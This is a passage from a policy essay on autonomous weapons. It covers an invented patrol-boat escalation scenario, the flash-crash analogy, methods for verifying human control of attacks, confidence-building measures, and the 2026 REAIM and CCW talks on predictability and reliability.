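4. After five seconds the northern boat has detected gunfire. Its software can't distinguish a warning from a miss, so it fires back.
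5. After six seconds the southern boat is under fire and fires back as well.

Neither boat has malfunctioned. The northern operator can't intervene because of the jamming. To intervene in time, the southern operator would have had to understand what was happening within about four seconds of the start. Each navy could have tested its boat for years against targets that neither jammed nor used radar, and found it predictable.

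Nobody could foresee the exchange without knowing the rules both boats follow. Neither navy wants to share its boat's rules, because the other could use them to provoke the boat on purpose. If even one meeting in 500 led to a fight, two fleets whose boats met ten times a week would have about a 65% chance of at least one fight in a year.

The navies could stop this sequence at several points. The northern boat could sail home when it lost its link, but the southern navy could then clear the strait with a jammer. The southern boat could sound a siren instead of firing a warning, with almost no downside. That choice is much harder for a designer who doesn't know the other boat's rules than for someone who has read the whole sequence.

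Human crews might have done better. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Scharre, observes that people can follow orders such as defending a territorial claim without starting a war, while a machine follows its programmed rules even when they no longer make sense. People also misjudge each other, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, but a crew that hears a burst of gunfire hit the water well ahead can at least consider whether it was a warning.

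After such a fight, both governments have to interpret it, but the southern government can't tell whether a northern leader wanted the shots fired, a commander set the rules badly or the software failed. If either government wants to stop, it may be unable to recall boats that have lost their communication links. Slow communication caused a similar problem in the War of 1812, when, as CNAS notes, the Battle of New Orleans took place after the peace treaty.

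### How far the stock-market comparison holds

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour in the "flash crash". At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. The two main American market regulators jointly reported that a fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster.

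Then an automatic safeguard halted trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. (Economists still argue about how much the one large seller mattered.)

The crash supports the argument about the patrol boats because it shows that simple rules, each reasonable to its owner, can form a loop that runs faster than people can follow.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to stopping an incident and dealing with its aftermath. The traders all used an exchange that could stop everyone at once, and the exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades. No authority has that power over the navies in a disputed strait, and a sinking can't be reversed. It would also be harder to establish what happened, because each navy would hold its own half of the evidence, while regulators could reconstruct the day from trading records.

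In other respects, such loops were more likely in the market, where thousands of programs traded continuously. Patrol boats meet only occasionally, and a navy can keep them apart. The flash crash is therefore good evidence that such loops can occur, but it can't be used to estimate how often weapons would enter one.

### What inspectors could check

States could try to prove to one another that their weapons can't attack without a human decision. The easiest rule to check would be a ban on all armed uncrewed craft, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and missile mounts. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban, since around 40 countries already have armed drones. Under the remaining proposals, states would try to distinguish remotely controlled weapons from autonomous ones.

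Mittelsteadt (2021) points out in *AI Verification* that inspectors don't need to see all of a weapon's subsystems. In a drone, they could leave the fuel system and operating system closed and examine only the part that releases weapons. If that part accepts a "fire" command only from a human's console, it doesn't matter what the closed parts contain. Inspectors would concentrate on the interface that filters commands, and engineers could keep its code short enough to read.

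This would reveal less than a full inspection, but few existing weapons have such clean divisions, so engineers would have to build them into new designs. A state could cheat by hiding a second route for commands or changing the software later. Even if the state did not cheat, Mittelsteadt's scheme could let software choose the target coordinates while a person sends the command to fire. Inspectors could confirm that the person pressed the button, but not that he or she had time to check the target.

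A quicker inspection would look for chips designed to run AI. Mittelsteadt recommends it mainly as a first pass, because ordinary processors can run AI too, especially in small drones. It has become less useful since 2021 because makers of phones and laptops now build AI circuits into many standard processors. It would also miss autonomous weapons that need no AI, such as the Phalanx gun, which was shooting at missiles automatically decades before such chips existed.

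Inspectors could detect later changes with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. An inspector could therefore keep the hash of the approved software without learning any secrets, and compare it with a new one a year later. If the two differ, someone has changed the software. But the inspector could not tell from the hash whether the change was a corrected spelling mistake or a new mode of attack, so every honest update would require another inspection. A state could also try to cheat by having the weapon report the hash of the approved software while running something else.

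Mittelsteadt also suggests continuous checking with an attached device that monitors the faint radiation a computer gives off while it runs code. An unusual pattern might indicate tampering, but legitimate updates would presumably change the pattern too.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a scheme in which an international organisation would check that a human controlled each attack. This avoids the update problem because the organisation would check what happened in an attack instead of what the weapon might do. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, and Altmann updated the scheme in 2024.

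1. A recorder at the console stores what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. Another recorder on the weapon stores the firing.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design everyone knows, computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time. It also sends the hash to a similar box on the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact.
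3. The state keeps the records. The organisation collects only the hashes.
4. Months later, when the records no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation picks some attacks at random, or because somebody has complained, and asks for the originals. It computes the hashes again and compares them.

A matching hash would prove that nobody had altered the record since the attack, and the times would show whether the command came before the shot. But the organisation could not be sure that the record was originally true. A state could feed false data into the recorder, or have an operator approve whatever the software suggested. It could also use weapons it never registered. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command.

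Random checks would catch some cheating. Suppose a state carries out 1,000 attacks and secretly lets software decide in ten of them. If the organisation checks 50 records, it has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If it checks 200, the chance rises to about 89%. It would still have to recognise the false record. Altmann suggests other signs, such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

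In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann claim that such records, together with inspections and national intelligence, should be enough to deter every member state from cheating. That seems too confident, since Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still needed to study cheating systematically and to develop and test the equipment.

| Method | What it could show | How it could fail |
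|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the firing subsystem | On that day, only a human command can fire the weapon | Hidden route for commands; later software |
| Searching for AI chips | No specialised chip controls the firing | Ordinary processors can run the software |
| Hashing the code | Whether the software has changed | False report of the old hash; harmless changes look the same as dangerous ones |
| Monitoring radiation | The computer is behaving unusually | Honest updates may look unusual too |
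| Sealed attack records | Nobody has altered the record since the attack | False data at the start; unregistered weapons |

None of these methods has to be perfect. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, whose standard was to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) consider verification challenging for any military software, but possible. An American government commission, however, called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable" and wanted research to change that.

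For anyone worried about accidents, a larger gap is that these methods show only who decided to fire, not whether the software identifies targets correctly. A state could pass every inspection with a remotely controlled boat whose software labels ferries as warships. Mittelsteadt mentions rules on thorough testing and demonstrations of safety as other options, but leaves them for further study. Foreign officers could watch a trial, but the host state would probably choose the conditions, including the weather. Even if the officers saw 100 encounters without a wrong shot, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of such encounters go wrong.

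Sealed records might be more useful for explaining accidents than for verifying a ban. Altmann suggests that states could adopt them before any treaty, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. After the fight in the strait, both navies could release the recordings from their boats. Together, the recordings would show the jamming, the radar, the warning burst and the reply in order, and neither navy could have edited its own. But the governments would need them within hours, not months.

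### Rules for behaviour that everyone can see

Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, data exchanges and codes of conduct, lower other states' fear of accident or surprise without banning a weapon. CNAS assesses a range of them as ideas to examine rather than firm recommendations.

States could publish how they test military AI without publishing the results, as the United States does with its legal reviews, but a rival may learn from this how to build better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre ask whether a state is in more danger from a rival's reliable weapons or from its unreliable ones. The answer probably depends on which methods states share. Methods for keeping a boat inside its permitted area, or shutting it down when it leaves, protect everybody nearby and do little to help it win a battle, while methods for recognising disguised targets do help it win. States could start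 with the methods for limits and shutdown, which *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* also suggests sharing.

An agreement on incidents looks more promising. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave near each other. The accord restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, provided signals, and set up regular meetings between the navies. It also barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming their guns at each other. It did not limit either side's fleet, and according to CNAS it is widely seen as a success.

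A similar agreement for autonomous craft would avoid much of the secrecy problem because other states can watch how a boat behaves without reading its code. In the invented strait, a rule against aiming a gun or a fire-control radar at a passing boat would have stopped the sequence at the second step.

Such agreements don't work everywhere. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued. India and China fought on their disputed border in 2020 despite several agreements, although both sides mostly avoided firearms, which probably reduced deaths. Rules also fail when obeying them becomes too dangerous. Before the First World War, custom required warships to follow set procedures before sinking merchant ships. A submarine that surfaced to do so could be sunk, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

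A state could also declare that its boats will fire only if fired upon. CNAS suggests that this rule could be stable if every state adopted it. But both boats in the strait had that rule, so the states would also have to agree on whether a warning burst counts as firing.

States could mark autonomous craft, for example with lights or a radio signal, to help other crews recognise them. But the marks may be unreliable, because a state could put them on the wrong boats and many boats switch between remote control and autonomy during a patrol. Crews have sometimes misunderstood which mode their own weapon was in, so a foreign crew judging by a light two kilometres away may do worse.

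States could agree to keep these weapons away from airliner routes or demilitarised zones. In disputed waters, where accidents may be most dangerous, a government may refuse such a limit because withdrawing its boats could look like giving up its claim. The limit would also be hard to enforce, because an observer can see an armed boat enter the area but can't tell whether it is operating autonomously. A rule that everyone can check would have to keep out all armed uncrewed boats, including remotely controlled ones.

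### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The broadest attempts to reassure other states have been public statements of principle. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. States that endorse it agree to carry out legal reviews, train personnel, test systems within well-defined uses, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding and has no inspectors. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia.

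The declaration's current status is unclear. The United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn it, but in February 2026, at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), it declined to endorse a text that addresses many of the same issues. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits.

| Summit | States endorsing the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
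| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 by July | No | No |

The earlier figures come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers at RSIS, a Singapore institute. The 2026 figure comes from a Spanish government list, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Only about a third of the 85 states that attended in 2026 agreed to the text at the summit itself. Delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The low number may therefore reflect diplomacy that month as much as views about the weapons. RSIS found no sign of whether a fourth summit would take place.

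The 2026 REAIM text recommends training personnel in a structured way before they use a system in operations and limiting each system to the uses for which testers have validated it. It also encourages states to share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessment, hold joint exercises, consider visits to one another's facilities and set up ways to communicate in a crisis. All of this is voluntary, and states are to share information and open facilities only where national security allows, an exception that probably covers most of the information a rival would want.

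Similar words can also hide different practices. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) find in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that the United States, Britain and India have adopted similar principles for military AI, while China has affirmed more general ones. They expect the four countries to apply ideas such as responsibility and reliability quite differently. A term's meaning can also change within one country, as it did when the Pentagon redefined responsible AI in January 2026.

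Statements still have some use, because officials who want more testing can cite them against colleagues who want less. But CNAS warns that a state whose conduct plainly contradicts its principles damages its own credibility and the principles themselves.

Unofficial talks continue between Chinese and American experts. UNIDIR (2026) reports that participants at A Coruña discussed a dialogue run by Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution. The experts can't commit their governments to anything, but this also makes it easier for them to talk about awkward cases such as the two patrol boats. (Governments hold separate expert discussions on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.)

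### Do allies and buyers get better evidence?

Allies have less to fear from sharing weaknesses. After an American Patriot shot down a British Tornado in 2003, a British board was able to investigate and publish its criticism of Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles. Iran had no comparable access after the *Vincennes* shot down its airliner. But fighting in the same coalition had not led anyone to correct Patriot's criteria before the Tornado's two crew members were killed.

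Buyers also have limited access to a weapon's software, even when they helped pay for the weapon. The F-35 fighter has a pilot, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but it relies heavily on software to identify threats. In 2006 Britain threatened to abandon the aircraft unless it received enough of the technology to operate its jets independently. In 2009 an American official told Reuters that no partner country would get the source code. Britain and Australia instead prepare their own mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise threats, at a shared laboratory on an American air base in Florida. They can adjust what the aircraft looks for, but they depend on the United States and the manufacturer for the program that uses the files.

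NATO's members share software as well as principles. In 2025 the alliance's military headquarters bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The program combines intelligence and helps staff find targets, but it doesn't fire weapons. Sharing it gives allied officers a common picture and common training, though a fault could mislead all of them at once.

Unlike a rival, a buyer can run the weapon itself. A navy that buys the boat-hunting gun can test it in its own strait, among its own ferries, without asking the supplier for the code. The results will apply only to the version it tested, so the contract should require the supplier to announce every update and let the navy keep the old version until it has tested the new one. A supplier with many customers may resist, because it would have to maintain several versions.

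## What have international talks agreed about predictability and reliability?

In 2026 states made a non-binding agreement that people should limit the targets, area and duration of autonomous attacks. They have not agreed that the weapons must be predictable or reliable. A July draft required both, but the version states adopted in September contains neither word.

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), and each binds only the states that join it. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts, whose members represent their governments, has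 done most of the work. It also decides by consensus.

### From principles to a draft

Three of the eleven guiding principles that the parties endorsed in 2019 concern the decision to field a weapon. States should assess and reduce risks during design, testing and deployment, and should check whether a new weapon is lawful. People must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to a machine. The principles set no performance standard, so a state could follow them all and still field a weapon that often attacks the wrong targets.

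The group's 2023 report was more practical. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, it called for adequate training and for limits on target types and the duration and scope of operations. Later that year the parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that United Nations (2025) documents repeat. The group therefore had to write the main provisions of an agreement before anyone had decided whether it would be a treaty.

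### What the July draft required

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft final report on 7 July. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep several of the draft's paragraphs. Paragraph 32 prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapon works. The draft also called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments".

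Paragraph 32 concerned a particular use of a weapon, while paragraph 39(c) concerned the weapon itself. If a navy sent the boat-hunting gun to a patch of ocean with no other traffic, the gun could do little harm even with a poor recogniser. The navy could therefore satisfy paragraph 32, but the gun would still fail paragraph 39(c). A munition with an excellent recogniser could pass paragraph 39(c), but a commander who let it search a busy town for three hours might well breach paragraph 32.

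The draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately" predictable and reliable, which left each government to decide what was adequate. A government would still have had to produce some evidence about the software that recognises targets, as well as about the plan of attack.

### What disappeared in September

The group officially adopted its report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that the final version no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also dropped references to design and development, the stages when engineers can do most to make a weapon predictable. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text, but did not say who had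 objected to which phrase.

In den Bosch described the result more favourably to a meeting the following week. A machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records him saying that the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement keeps part of the idea of predictability, but people can understand a weapon well enough to know that they can't predict what it will do. For example, a crew may know that nobody has tried their recogniser in a crowded strait.

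The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that the September text places autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command. Under it, states are to set appropriate limits on an operation's scale, target types, duration and area, and make it possible to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. They are also to guard against biased data and automation bias, which in practice would require training.

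The text therefore keeps the limits but drops the standard that would help a commander decide how strict they should be. A ten-minute search and a three-hour search both have a time limit, but civilians are far more likely to arrive during the longer one. To show that only the ten-minute limit is appropriate, somebody has to state how sure the commander must be about the effects.

In a later paper, which 日本時事新聞 also describes, the ICRC complained that the experts had only confirmed general principles of the law of war. It noted that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not appear in the final text.

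Earlier drafts also limited autonomous attacks to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, but this limit was dropped before July. The ICRC wants it restored because such objects seldom become civilian between launch and impact. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military objective during the trip, but it may be full of ordinary passengers by the time a weapon reaches it.

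### Phrases that governments read differently

The group reached consensus on the wording, but its members did not all agree on what it meant. A United Nations transcript of the group's last day records Türkiye's reservations about several paragraphs. In its view, "must" only restates a state's existing duties, so states outside Additional Protocol I, including Türkiye, would review new weapons according to their own obligations. Türkiye also denied that "control and human judgment" creates a new legal standard or requires constant human control, and denied any duty to share source code or training data.

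In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had already objected to the wording that introduced the draft's section on reviews and precautions. The wording described these as measures for states to take "in addition to their legal obligations". Article 36 legally requires many states to conduct reviews, so the phrase could make those reviews look optional.

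Governments also argued about which weapons the text covers. It excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the time. The chair said for the record that a "specific group of targets" means one those people have picked out, such as a particular formation. The text applies if they choose only a category and the machine decides which members to attack. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction. The chair added that coverage depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended use, so a state couldn't exempt an armed boat by describing its autonomous mode as a backup.

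### Two more years in November

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. According to the final document, as reported by 日本時事新聞, the parties endorsed the September elements and told the expert group to turn them into a complete text by consensus. The group must spell out how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states can carry it out, and consider whether the law needs further development. In 2028 it is to report on the legal form the text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

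The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. The United States had asked for five years, with a first version of a non-binding text by the end of 2029. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted 25 days of meetings in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The parties left open whether any resulting text would be binding, and could not agree on the conference's agenda or rules of procedure.

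Reports differ on who prevented a treaty mandate. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, which named the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, mentioned only "some delegations" that objected to the word "negotiate", after which everyone settled on "develop". A Swissinfo article, excerpted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, named the United States "among others". The final document identifies no objectors. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, left out Türkiye, although its delegate had told the expert group in September that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty. The delegate's statement suggests that the United States and Russia were not the only opponents, though it doesn't prove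 that Türkiye blocked anything in November.

### What governments have said for themselves

The Russian, British and Chinese positions below come from their statements at the September meeting after the expert group had finished, and the Turkish position comes from the group's last day. The American position and that of the seven states come from working papers submitted in November. The ICRC's position comes from its statement after the conference, which Anews reported.

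| Government or body | Binding rules? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Yes, urgently | Ban unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people; restrict the rest |
| Austria and six others | Yes, a protocol with a deadline | States should settle the remaining disputes while negotiating |
| United States | No | A non-binding text is quicker to apply and easier to revise; nobody has shown a need for new legal limits |
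| Russia | No new limits | Existing law applies fully; each state should choose its own form of human control |
| Türkiye | No | A text should record what states agree on without creating obligations |
| China | Not stated | Supports developing rules under a mandate that everyone accepts |
| United Kingdom | Not stated | Wants a mandate with broad support that builds on the September text |

The American position is not new. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to start negotiating a binding instrument. Russia's delegate said in September that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that the law of war exists to prevent, and the United States argued in November that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. Both governments could be right about particular weapons, but the argument depends on knowing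 how those weapons behave, so it would be easier to accept if these governments wanted to keep a requirement for predictability.

A majority of the Convention's parties support negotiating a treaty, but a majority is not enough under the consensus rule. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties. By the middle of the November conference the total had reached 98, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

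The UN General Assembly decides by majority. On 29 October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on the Convention's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The resolution doesn't bind the parties, and not every state that voted for negotiating "an instrument" supports a treaty; the campaign counts fewer than 163 that do. But the vote makes a treaty outside the Convention easier to imagine. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions took that route in 1997 and 2008, after the consensus rule had held them up. Those treaties bind only the states that joined, which do not include the United States, Russia or China.

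### Could "unpredictable" work as a legal standard?

Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Under that wording, a commander wouldn't have to know which enemy radar a munition will hit. A rule that required users to know which object a weapon would strike would ban nearly every autonomous weapon, including a radar-hunting munition used on an empty desert range.

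Governments that consider existing law sufficient can point out that it already covers much of this. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects an attacker can't limit as the protocol requires, and attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm. The ICRC itself described the July draft's paragraph 32 as putting the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

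Judging attacks by what people expected leaves a gap in the law, though. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić partly by what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. Suppose a recogniser mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher because of a reflection that nobody had thought to test. The commander can argue that nobody could have expected the attack, and the less anyone knows about the weapon, the stronger that argument is. A ban on unpredictable weapons would make it unlawful to launch a weapon so poorly understood. The counterargument is that attackers must already do everything feasible to verify their targets, so launching it may be unlawful anyway. Both readings are plausible, which is a reason to state the rule explicitly.

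The standard would have to apply mostly to how weapons are used, because the same gun can be predictable in open water but unpredictable in a strait. A ban in all circumstances would be appropriate for only a few designs, perhaps a weapon that keeps learning after launch with no limits on what it learns.

A government could test how well it can predict a weapon's behavior. Before a trial in the strait, the navy's testers would write down a prediction that the gun will mistake at most 1 ferry in 100 for an attack boat. They would then run the gun past 300 ferries with its barrel locked. If the prediction is right, the gun should make eight or more mistakes in only about 1% of such trials. If it makes twenty, the testers don't understand it well enough to use it in the strait, however well it did in open water.

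The gun could pass the test and still be unacceptable. If it misidentifies one ferry in five, it should stay switched off in the strait, even if its testers predicted that error rate exactly. A rule on predictability therefore needs a rule on reliability as well, and paragraph 39(c) had both. The testers would also have to predict how the gun behaves under enemy interference, because they could be right about 300 ferries and still not know about a jammer that would make every copy fail at once.

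The law of war already relies on vague terms such as "excessive" and "feasible", so vagueness is a weaker objection than it may seem. The Convention's amended protocol on mines also sets a numerical reliability standard. Of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, at most 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. The United States, Russia and China are all parties to the protocol. But a mine's timer behaves much the same in most fields, whereas the error rate of target-recognition software can change greatly from one place to the next. Instead of setting a single figure, a protocol on autonomous weapons could more sensibly require each government to set one for each setting and support it with evidence.

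Each government would probably judge its own weapons, as it does in legal reviews, because the Convention has no inspectors and at least one government, Türkiye, denies any duty to share code or training data. A rule on predictability would therefore be hard to enforce, but a military lawyer could still use it to refuse approval for a weapon whose testers had made no prediction, or whose prediction had proved wrong. Parties to the mines protocol report every year on how they meet its technical requirements, and states could describe in a similar report how they test their predictions, without revealing the results.

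A state could give stronger proof by depositing a cryptographic hash of each prediction before fielding the weapon, as in the scheme for sealing attack records. If the gun later sank a ferry, the state could release the original prediction, and other governments could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it after the accident. They would learn whether the navy had foreseen such a mistake, had approved the gun for that strait, and had any evidence for its estimate. The state would have to commit in advance to releasing its predictions, because a government with a choice would release only those that made it look careful.
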